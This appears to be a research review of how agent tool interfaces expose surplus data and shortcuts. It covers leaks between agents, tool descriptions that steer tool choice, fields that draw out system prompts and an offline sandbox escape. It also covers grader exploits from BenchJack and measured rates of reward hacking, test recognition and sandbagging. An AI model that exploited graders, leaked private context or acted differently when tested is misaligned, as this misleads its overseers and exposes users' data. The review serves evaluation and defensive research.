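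OWASP illustrates mass assignment with a ride-sharing app. When a user opens their profile, the server returns a name, an age and a credit balance. When the user edits the profile, the app sends back only the name and the age. An attacker adds a credit balance of 99,999 to that request, and the server saves it. The two faults combine here, because the attacker learns which property to set from the surplus data in the first response.

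The order lookup could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the code behind `get_order` copies every parameter it receives into the order record, whether or not the schema lists it. The agent has already seen the names of the other fields, so it could make this call:

```json
{"order_id": "4471", "dispatched": "2026-03-06"}
```

The dispatch date moves back by three days, and with economy shipping the delivery date becomes 14 March, the date in the staff note. An agent might make this change without considering the score, perhaps to make the record match what a colleague told the customer. If the grader calculates the right answer from the live record, 14 March now earns full marks. If it uses the stored answer, 14 March is still wrong, and the shop's record also has a false dispatch date.

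A harness that checks calls against the schema would reject this call because `dispatched` isn't a listed parameter. It would accept a call with `set_service`, which is listed and can also change the delivery date. A schema check doesn't show whether the current task gives the agent any reason to make a call.

In 2023, OWASP merged the two faults into one entry called Broken Object Property Level Authorization, as Security Boulevard's *OWASP Updates Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023) explains. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* gives the reason, which is that both come from failing to check permissions for each property of an object. A system may correctly decide that an agent can open order 4471 and still not decide which lines of the order it can read or change. For the order lookup, those decisions could look like this:

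| Property | Support staff | Agent that finds delivery dates |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | Read | Read |
| `dispatched` | Read | Read |
| `service` | Read and change | Read |
| `staff_notes` | Read and change | No access |
| `expected_answer` | No access | No access |

The two columns differ for `service` and `staff_notes`, so permissions that are correct for the support desk are too broad for the agent.

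Inherited parameters can give an agent unintended access even through software that the task's designer doesn't think of as a tool. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reported that a field inherited from a standard model API had given an agent web access during an offline test. Developers have since fixed the affected software.

### Surplus data passed between agents

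An agent that receives surplus data can pass it on. Suppose the agent in the order lookup asks a second agent how long delivery will take. The second agent needs only the word "economy", but the first may find it easier to forward the whole record. The second agent could then read 17 March from the last line, subtract the dispatch date and reply "eight days" without looking anything up. The first agent's final answer would be correct, and the exchange would look sensible even to someone reading its tool calls.

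*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often private data travels in this way. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents can access 29 sensitive fields but need only three. An agent scheduling a follow-up appointment, for instance, needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Experts in each area decided which fields each task required.

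The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. After discarding 21 incomplete runs, they had 4,979 pairs. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary sensitive field appeared, word for word or paraphrased, and used a language model to detect the paraphrases. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

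With two agents, the final output leaked in 27.2% of runs and the messages between the agents in 68.8%. The agents' shared memory leaked in 46.7%. The rates varied greatly by model:

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages between agents leaked | Output clean, but messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
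| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The study's best-known figure comes from the last column. In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, or 41.7%, data leaked inside the system but an auditor who read only the final output would have found nothing wrong. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as output-only audits missing 41.7% of violations, but the percentage refers to all runs, including those without any leak. Data leaked in 68.9% of runs, or about 3,430. The audit would have missed 2,076 of these, or about 60%, which is a higher miss rate than the usual wording suggests.

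All five models date from 2024, and the tests ran between October 2025 and January 2026, so the rates may not apply to current models. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how multi-agent systems pass data around, and messages did leak more often than outputs for every model. But rates ranged from 28% to 96% across models under the same conditions, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot too.

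The overall level also depends on the test. Half of the scenarios in the main experiment included an attack, such as instructions planted in a document. In a smaller experiment without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs across four popular software frameworks. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks, but these can't be the main reason, because messages in the main experiment leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind. The smaller experiment must have differed in some other way, perhaps in its choice of scenarios, so 68.8% is a poor estimate for any particular system.

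A leak by this definition isn't necessarily a breach. If both agents run on the same company's servers and nobody else can read their messages, the patient's diagnosis hasn't reached an outsider. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish data that a system uses internally from data that an attacker can recover from something visible. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept the distinction but argue that unnecessary copies give an attacker more places to look, and that privacy laws may require companies to limit internal sharing too.

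Even a message that stays internal can matter to someone evaluating an agent's ability, because a leaked reference answer compromises the evaluation as soon as the second agent reads it.

In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, the agents also sent unnecessary sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases, while their final outputs leaked almost nothing. This suggests that a tool with a free-text parameter will often receive more than it needs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers built a deliberately flawed investment adviser whose instructions told agents to verify a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. They write that all five models sent sensitive data to external tools, although their own counts show none for GPT-4o. Each model ran only once, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

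Filters on the final output don't prevent internal leaks. In a set of scenarios without attacks, one such filter cut output leaks from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. The researchers then built a prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures came in scenarios where the second agent legitimately needed the data.

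## Field names, descriptions and values that steer agents

The wording of tools also affects what agents do, and removing unneeded data from messages does not change that wording. Developers write tool names, descriptions and parameter lists partly for other programmers and partly for the software that checks calls, but a language model reads all of them as part of its prompt.

### How a schema becomes part of the prompt

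*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) prints the template it uses to present tools to a model. The template contains a heading, a sentence permitting the model to call functions, the full schema of every available tool, and an explanation of how to format a call. The user's request follows, and the model continues the text. A tool call is part of that continuation. The harness recognizes it by its format and passes it to the real function.

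According to *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the common ways of connecting models to tools all show the model a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model doesn't see the function's code. The schema can contain further names and descriptions, default values, lists of allowed values, and marks for required parameters. A program that validates calls enforces the required marks and ignores the descriptions, but a language model receives all of these parts as words in its context, and any of them can change what it writes next.

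Suppose the shop's developers write out the schema for the order lookup in full:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Returns the complete record of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":    {"type": "string"},
      "set_service": {"type": "string",
                      "enum": ["economy", "express"],
                      "description": "The shipping service."}
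    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

A second version differs only in its last entry:

```json
    "required": ["order_id", "set_service"]
```

The second version might come from a support screen that staff opened only to change a delivery. With the first version, an agent that needs a delivery date can send the order number alone. The second also requires the name of a shipping service. The agent can't know the current service until it has read the order, so it has to ask someone, give up or guess.

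If the agent guesses "express", the tool upgrades the parcel and returns a record that lists express shipping. If express takes two days, the agent adds two days to the dispatch date of 9 March and reports 11 March, which is correct for the order it has just altered. Because of one entry in a list, an agent that was asked only for information has changed a customer's delivery.

### Descriptions and the choice of tool

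Faghih and colleagues measured how much a tool's description affects whether a model picks it. They took requests from a benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), each with a single suitable tool. They then added a copy of the tool that worked identically but had an edited description, and counted how often the model called each version correctly.

The researchers ran every pair of tools in both orders to balance out the effect of list position. When both copies of a tool had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 76.7% and never correctly used the second. A developer who copies a list of tools therefore inherits its order, which can decide which of two similar tools an agent uses.

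The table gives the number of correct uses of the edited tool for each correct use of the original:

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and the model should call it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.43 | 0.99 |
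| Over 100,000 users trust it | 1.29 | 1.01 |

Of these additions, only the usage example helps a model call the tool, and it had one of the smaller effects on GPT-4.1. An instruction to use the tool worked far better on both models. Such instructions can also get into an inherited tool without anyone meaning to steer an agent. Someone writing a description for new support staff might tell them to open the order record first for every customer question, and an agent with the same tool could follow that advice even when it doesn't need the record.

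The experiment covers models from 2025 and earlier. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that lets an application connect a model to tools written by others. In data on 367,174 such tools, the researchers found that tools for the same job often took different parameters. For example, the 169 records of tools called `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

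Li and colleagues presented groups of tools that could all carry out the request and differed in only one respect. To separate the effect of wording from that of position, they modeled the probability that a model picks the tool in position *i* as

*P*(*i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x* is 1 for a tool with one version of the wording and 0 for a tool with the other, β is the effect of the wording, and γ is the effect of the position. If β is 3.82, an agent is about 46 times (exp(3.82)) as likely to choose a tool with the favored wording as one with the other wording, after adjusting for position.

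That value was the median size of the clear effects when the parameter schema varied, compared with 1.48 when the server's name varied. The models also tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained parameters or return values, while tool names rarely affected their choices. In most comparisons between two tools that differed only in name, the models mainly picked whichever came first.

Renaming one parameter could sharply reduce how often models chose a tool. When Li and colleagues changed the name of an email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id`, the five models chose the tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. With `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because `recipient_id` sounds like an internal identifier, whereas the request supplied an email address. Adding the same field description to both tools removed the drop, which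 supports this explanation.

These experiments mostly measure choices between equally good tools, so either choice is harmless. When a request required copying a second person and only one tool had a `cc` parameter, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial. Without such a request, the extra optional parameter made little difference. But when the tool with `cc` also used `recipient_id`, three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they chose a tool that could not send the copy, which suggests that a parameter's name can sometimes outweigh what the task requires.

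Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and didn't run the tools. An agent that reasons about its options, or discovers after a failed call that it chose badly, might be less sensitive to wording.

### Required fields and invented values

A description influences an agent's choice, but a required parameter limits which calls it can make. If the agent lacks a required value, it may invent one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by giving 13 models the same material and question and varying only the form of the answer.

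In the main test, a model saw a social media post and its like and reply counts, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in ordinary prose, in a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value for every field, or in a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote. Since the model saw no replies, any specific description of the reactions was invented.

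| Model | Invented an answer in prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence that the form can cause a model to invent answers. When responding in prose, it almost always identified the missing evidence, and it always used the form's option to avoid answering when there was one. But it invented an answer in all 40 trials with required fields.

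The other results are less clear-cut than Usman's summary, which emphasizes that ten of the 13 models reached 100%. Nine of those ten are open models that already invented reactions in at least 65% of their prose answers, so most of their errors didn't depend on required fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the form than without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0% by refusing to fill in the form and explaining the problem in prose. That explanation would be useful to a person, but a program expecting JSON would treat it as a failure.

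The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list. It never invented a quote, because the quote field accepted any text, so it could write that none was available. The `set_service` parameter resembles the mood field, since neither "economy" nor "express" means "leave this unchanged".

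An instruction in the prompt doesn't reliably stop models from inventing answers. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no data on reactions. When the fields were required, four models, including GPT-5.5, still invented an answer every time. Phi-4 stopped inventing answers completely, and Claude Opus 4.8 did well with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials.

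Usman's models also had to answer in a single reply. A tool-using agent can ask the user for a missing value or look for it elsewhere, so it has less reason to invent one. However, *System 1 agents* (2026) found that on 174 requests lacking a required value, agents built on language models chose the right tool, filled in the stated values and reported the missing one in at most 5.7% of cases. The method proposed in the paper did so in 86.2% to 93.7%. An agent could also fail this test by choosing the wrong tool, and there was no version in which the same parameter was optional. The result suggests that invention isn't confined to single-reply forms, but only Usman's comparison isolates the effect of the form.

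### Clearer schema text during training

Clearer text might help a model that overlooks which parameters are required or which values they accept. Hu and colleagues use this idea in SEAL, a method for training tool-using agents with reinforcement learning. During training, SEAL adds "[required]" to the descriptions of required parameters and lists the allowed values of others. It also adds a note that the agent must supply required parameters exactly and must not invent tools.

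This text repeats constraints already in the schema, so it reveals no answers. SEAL also uses a diagnosis of what went wrong to give agents hints after certain errors and to adjust how strongly each attempt affects training. The researchers remove all the added text before testing, so a better score must come from what the agent learned.

They trained three models on 400 multi-turn BFCL tasks and tested them on 400 others:

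| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75% | 9.25% | 14.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00% | 30.75% | 40.25% |
| ToolACE-2 8B | 32.00% | 38.50% | 46.75% |

SEAL helped all three models, but the results don't show how much the schema annotations contributed, because every simpler version of SEAL that Hu and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-7B kept them. The version with fixed hints and the same weight for every kind of failure scored 34.75%, four percentage points above ordinary reinforcement learning. The annotations, the fixed hints or the weighting could account for some of that difference. It is also only 16 of the 400 test tasks, and the researchers trained each version once.

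Averaged over the three models, SEAL's advantage over ordinary training was smallest, about 5.7 points, on tasks where the user had left out a necessary value, and largest, about 10.3 points, on tasks that lacked a necessary function. Hu and colleagues suggest that the schema can't help much with missing values because an agent has to notice the gap in the user's request. Another possibility, raised by Usman's results, is that emphasizing that a parameter is required helps an agent remember a value it has but encourages it to invent one it lacks, though SEAL's tests can't check this.

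The error hints also carry a small risk of leaking information about the reference answer, because SEAL selects them using the grader's verdicts, which depend on that answer. Hu and colleagues prove that with *n* possible sets of hints, one round adds at most log₂(*n*) bits about the reference answer to what the agent already sees, so eight sets add at most three bits. They note that a single bit can be enough to decide between two possible answers, and that information can accumulate over several rounds.

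### Parameter names and private context

A model that has no value for a parameter may invent one or take one from its context that fits the parameter's name. The context can include the user's earlier messages, results from other tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, a demonstration for the security company HiddenLayer, Pearcy (2025) took a tool that adds two numbers and gave it extra parameters that the addition didn't use. These parameters were named after parts of the model's context, such as the conversation history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled them in, sending the tool the conversation and the system prompt along with the two numbers. Pearcy notes that the model didn't respond the same way every time but gives no success rates. In a follow-up for HiddenLayer, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) reproduced the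 effect with models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in consumer products.

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested six coding agents and found that tool parameters could draw out hidden instructions more effectively than direct requests in most combinations of agent and model. They attribute this to models learning to refuse such requests in conversation but treating a tool's parameters as a form to complete.

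In these demonstrations, an attacker chose the names, but an inherited parameter could have the same effect without an attacker. For example, a developer might once have added a `conversation_history` parameter to a tool to investigate complaints, and every agent that later receives the tool may send it the user's messages. More commonly, a tool has a broad parameter such as `notes` or `context`. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 interface specifications for custom versions of ChatGPT, of which 36.9% had at least one such loosely defined text field.

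Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. For each task, a model received a request, some private details and a tool schema, and proposed a call. For example, a hotel booking might include the guest's passport number and home address because they were in the user's profile. No one tried to manipulate the models. On the 60 everyday tasks, the models averaged 97% task success but also an 84% rate of releasing details they should have withheld or asked about first.

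A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced that rate to less than 4% but cut task success to 75%. The models may have overapplied the instruction and withheld details the tools needed.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SEAL's, recorded complete sequences of tool calls by nine agents. The agents scored 92 to 98 out of 100 on invented business tasks, yet they often sent private facts to tools that didn't need them. They disclosed such facts at about 51% of the opportunities in support tickets, the highest rate, and about 35% in handoffs to another team. Support tickets and handoffs usually involve writing a summary for someone else, as do the messages between agents in AgentLeak.

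Both benchmarks show that agents overshare through ordinary tools, but neither changed a parameter's name while keeping everything else the same. They therefore can't separate the effect of the name `notes` from the effect of letting agents write anything in the field. An experiment could give the same free-text parameter the names `notes`, `customer_background` and `delivery_instructions` and compare what agents put in it. This would be especially useful for inherited parameters, because developers can often rename them more easily than change their function.

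### Displayed budgets

A harness may also show an agent how many steps, tokens or minutes it has left. This can help the agent finish in time, but the number may be wrong if a developer copied it from another task.

Suppose the agent in the order lookup has read the record and must decide whether to look up the transit time. If it answers now, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes one more call, it has a 95% chance. Let *d* be the probability that the harness ends the attempt before the agent can answer. Making the call is worthwhile if

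0.95(1 − *d*) > 0.50

which holds as long as *d* is below about 47%. An agent that sees "0 calls remaining" would reasonably answer at once. If the real limit is 20 calls, the display has cost the agent 45 percentage points of accuracy without affecting its ability to do the task. A number that is too high could cause the opposite mistake, with the agent still checking details when the harness cuts it off.

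This calculation shows how a sensible agent would respond to a budget it believed. Real models may ignore the number or react to it too strongly. A researcher could test this by keeping the real limit fixed, varying only the displayed one, and recording the number of calls and answer accuracy. If both limits varied, it would be unclear whether the agent responded to the number or ran out of time.

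### Signs that a task is a test

Interface details can also reveal that a task isn't real. Suppose order 4471 belongs to "Test Customer", whose email address ends in `example.com`, a domain reserved for examples. All the other orders in the shop have the same price, and the tool list includes `submit_final_answer`, which no support desk would need. The inherited `expected_answer` field is also a strong hint that someone plans to check the result. The designer may have overlooked these details because none of them affects how the software works.

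In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) compare evaluating AI agents to analyzing malicious software. Analysts run a suspicious program in an isolated environment, and some programs behave harmlessly when they detect it. Aonzo and colleagues argue that if an agent can observe the conditions of its evaluation, those conditions become part of its input and may affect its behavior, whether or not the agent has any goal of its own. They don't suggest that AI agents are malicious. File structure, prompts and tool results can all provide cues that an agent is being evaluated.

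Recognizing a test is separate from acting differently because of it. Aonzo and colleagues cite several 2025 results on recognition. Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Nguyen and colleagues found that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, can tell test prompts from real ones. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the ability to distinguish them grows predictably with model size in open models.

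A successful probe shows that information about the test is present inside the model. As with the robot arm's inputs, this doesn't show that the model uses it. Asking a model whether it is in a test may also prompt it to consider the possibility when it otherwise wouldn't have.

There is also some evidence that models change their behavior. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately did worse on certain ability tests while performing normally elsewhere. In other experiments, researchers trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and the behavior survived standard safety training. These experiments show that such behavior is possible, but the researchers set up the conditions or trained the behavior on purpose, so the results don't show how often a model reacts to a placeholder name in an ordinary benchmark.

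To measure the effect of a placeholder, a researcher could run two versions of the order lookup, one for "Test Customer" and one for an ordinary name, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the agent describes the first version as a test in 90% of runs and the second in 20%, but changes the shipping service without permission in 5% of runs of both. The agent has recognized the placeholder, but there is no sign that this affected how it treated the order. If it instead made unauthorized changes in 1% of runs with the placeholder and 5% with the ordinary name, the placeholder would have made the agent look safer than it is with ordinary customers.

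Even then, the reason could be mundane. An agent may decline to email `example.com` because nobody can receive the message, without believing that it is being evaluated. The result would still be a poor guide to how the agent handles real addresses in use, so the difference between the two versions matters whatever caused it.

The experiments on tool choice may have looked artificial to the models. Faghih and colleagues gave models two tools whose names differed only by a final 1 or 2. Li and colleagues offered up to five nearly identical tools and used fictitious recipients with addresses such as `kevin@example.com`. A model that recognized an experiment might have chosen more or less carefully than it would for a real user. Since every condition shared these features, they can't explain why one description did better than another, but they could have made the differences larger or smaller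 than in real use.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) tests agents by planting a tool that resembles the right one but has a specific flaw, such as a required argument that the agent cannot supply. An agent that calls this tool has failed to check whether the call is possible. The planted tool must look plausible, because an agent might avoid an obvious fake without checking its arguments.

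## Measuring whether agents use what an interface exposes

A canary tool tests whether an agent notices one particular flaw. Finding out how often agents exploit the fields, files and permissions that developers leave in an interface takes broader methods, and researchers have mainly used three:

| Method | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search a benchmark for exploits | Can an agent get a high score without doing the task? | Whether agents do so when nobody asks them to |
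| Plant a shortcut that software can detect | How often do agents take this shortcut? | Whether they would take an accidental one as often |
| Examine records of ordinary runs | How often did agents gain from a shortcut that was already there? | Shortcuts that left no recognizable trace |

### Searching a benchmark for exploits

BenchJack, the tool that found WebArena's exposed answer files, automates the search. It directs a coding agent through three main stages:

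1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code to learn how a run starts, how the grader computes a score, and where the grader receives anything that a tested agent controls. It also lists every task.
2. **Flaw scan.** The agent checks the code for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code-analysis programs. It records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
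3. **Exploit construction.** The agent writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official starting command, examines the tasks where it failed and tries again.

The exploit may use only information a model could observe and actions it could take in a normal run, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand. Without these rules, BenchJack could get full marks by editing the grader.

| Class | Flaw | Example |
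|---|---|---|
| V1 | The agent and the grader share an environment | In SWE-bench Verified, a small file added by the agent can turn every test result into a pass |
| V2 | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 of its questions with their answers |
| V3 | The grader executes text from the agent | AgentBench runs some submitted answers as Python code |
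| V4 | The agent's answer can instruct the model that grades it | WebArena inserts the answer into the grading prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| V5 | The grader matches text too loosely | One WebArena answer that lists "yes", "no" and the numbers from 0 to 999 passes many tasks |
| V6 | The scoring rules have a gap | OSWorld passes 30 tasks if the agent's last action declares the task infeasible |
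| V7 | The grader trusts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| V8 | The agent has permissions it doesn't need | An AgentBench container can control the container software of the computer it runs on |

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how much of a score is at risk. A working exploit confirms only the flaws it uses, and some of the others may be harmless by themselves.

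These results measure what an agent can exploit, not how often agents do so unprompted. BenchJack studied the grader's code and had instructions to maximize the score without doing the tasks, while an ordinary agent usually has neither the code nor such instructions.

Other researchers have asked agents to cheat without showing them the grader's code. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, added a prompt that encouraged exploits, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit, also of 1,860 tasks, in which three frontier models found exploits in 409 (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks.

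Both works report 3,632 successful attempts, so they probably draw on the same data, although *Terminal Wrench* counts only 331 exploitable tasks (18%). If those are all the successes, fewer than one attempt in ten worked even when the prompt asked for an exploit. The 22% is the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, and each task was attempted more than 20 times on average.

### Planting a shortcut in a game

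To measure what agents do without such a prompt, researchers can build a shortcut into a task and record which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) does this with TextArena, a collection of text-based games. A wrapper around each game adds an imitation file system, with commands for listing, reading and writing files. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, one of the files contains the word.

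For each planted hack, the designer writes a function *h*(*o*, *a*) that equals 1 if action *a*, taken after observation *o*, triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. Every action passes through the wrapper, so the wrapper can evaluate *h* at each step without a person or model having to judge whether the agent cheated.

Roth and colleagues planted four kinds of hack. In single-player games, an agent could read the solution or exploit a bug in the rules, whose source code was among the files. In two-player games, it could read the opponent's instructions or write text that the opponent would see. The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with five attempts per game. Each attempt was three consecutive games that the model could remember, and the attempt counted as a hack if the model triggered a hack in any of the three.

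| Model | Read the solution | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's prompt | Edited opponent's prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
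| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

The bug column is the least reliable measure of cheating. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug allows a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a model that loses track of the disks can trigger it by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Such mistakes could explain why Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, triggered bugs in 36% of attempts but never used the other hacks. Without the bug column, the models' averages range from 0% to about 27%.

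In a separate experiment with five models and three games, the researchers varied the instructions. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, others told the model to follow them, and the strictest explicitly forbade hacking. All five models hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but the strictest prompts did not eliminate hacking. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and two models hacked less when threatened. Harder games generally led to more hacking.

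In another experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, and those that had read the solution once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues treat this as a sign of deliberate exploitation. The models could also have been returning to a file they had already found useful, since the standard Wordle prompt didn't prohibit reading other files.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar design to command-line tasks. The designer again specifies the hacks in advance, and a wrapper between the agent and the task flags them automatically. Command-line tasks bring the method closer to ordinary programming work, where agents have a good reason to look through files.

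### Optional shortcuts in data

The data an agent is asked to analyze can also contain a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build programs that predict a value from 50 measurements. The agents tried to improve their scores on a public test set. The researchers then ran the finished programs on a held-out set that the agents never saw and that lacked the shortcut.

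In one task, every row had an identifier for the user, device or other entity that it came from. The value to predict was

*y* = β·*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

where β·*x* is the part that a program can learn from the measurements *x*, and *b*ₑ is a fixed amount for entity *e* that has nothing to do with them. If entity 12's training rows are about three points higher than the measurements suggest, a program can add three points to every test row from entity 12. This works on the public test set, which has the same entities, and fails on the held-out set, which has new ones.

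A second task had no identifiers, but its public test set contained near-copies of training rows. In a third task, coin flips determined the labels, so an agent could consistently score above 50% only by fitting its program to the public test labels.

Two language models judged whether each finished program relied on a shortcut. Half of the runs included a rule that warned against shortcuts such as duplicates and overlapping entities:

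| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Across both conditions, the rate was 57.1%, and individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. Kimi K2.5's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. The rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop.

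The runs without the rule are questionable evidence of cheating. Learning a separate adjustment for each user is ordinary practice when a program will serve the same users later, and nobody had told the agents that the held-out set would contain new users. Whether relying on the identifier makes sense depends on where the program will be used, as with the inherited field in the two-cue example. The 54.0% rate is stronger evidence because those agents had a specific warning.

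Prasad and colleagues also found that most agents recognized the shortcut in the large majority of runs where they used it, but did not always consider it improper. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs but still submitted the program.

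### Do planted shortcuts resemble accidental ones?

Some planted shortcuts closely match real mistakes. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier work that found that overlap between training and test data is one of the most common errors in research that uses machine learning. The file with the opponent's prompt imitates a configuration file left exposed by mistake.

But an agent usually has to find a planted file, whereas it receives many inherited fields without looking for them. In the order lookup, every agent that reads the order also receives `expected_answer`, so a test that flags access to the field would flag all of them. A designer could instead put a false date in the field, such as 21 March. An agent that reports 21 March has almost certainly copied it. This test would still miss an agent that works out the date, notices the conflict and keeps its own answer.

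The setting can also look artificial. Wordle doesn't require a file system, so a model given one may treat exploring it as part of the game, which would raise the measured rate. Or it may treat the task as a possible test and behave more carefully than usual, which would lower the rate.

Planting a shortcut in every test task can also overstate how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary runs. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks expose an answer, and agents copy an exposed answer 30% of the time. Agents would copy answers in 30% of the runs with planted answers but only 3% of ordinary runs.

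Roth and colleagues say their method assumes a clean starting environment and is poorly suited to complex ones that already have bugs. Large environments built from many reused parts are the most likely to have accumulated inherited fields, so the method is hardest to apply where accidental shortcuts are probably most common.

### Three kinds of evidence from one run

Records of ordinary runs are realistic, but someone has to work out what happened in them. HackDetect starts with the task's rules, the log of the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's output. Software first picks out events that deserve attention, such as reading a private file. A language model then examines each event for evidence of exposure, exploitation and credit for the affected work. HackDetect doesn't require evidence of exploitation if the grader made the error on its own.

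The model must cite log entries, files and lines for each finding, and software checks that they exist. If an agent reads a hidden answer but doesn't use it, HackDetect doesn't count the score as misleading. Roth and colleagues' wrapper would count the same action as a hack, so the rates from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

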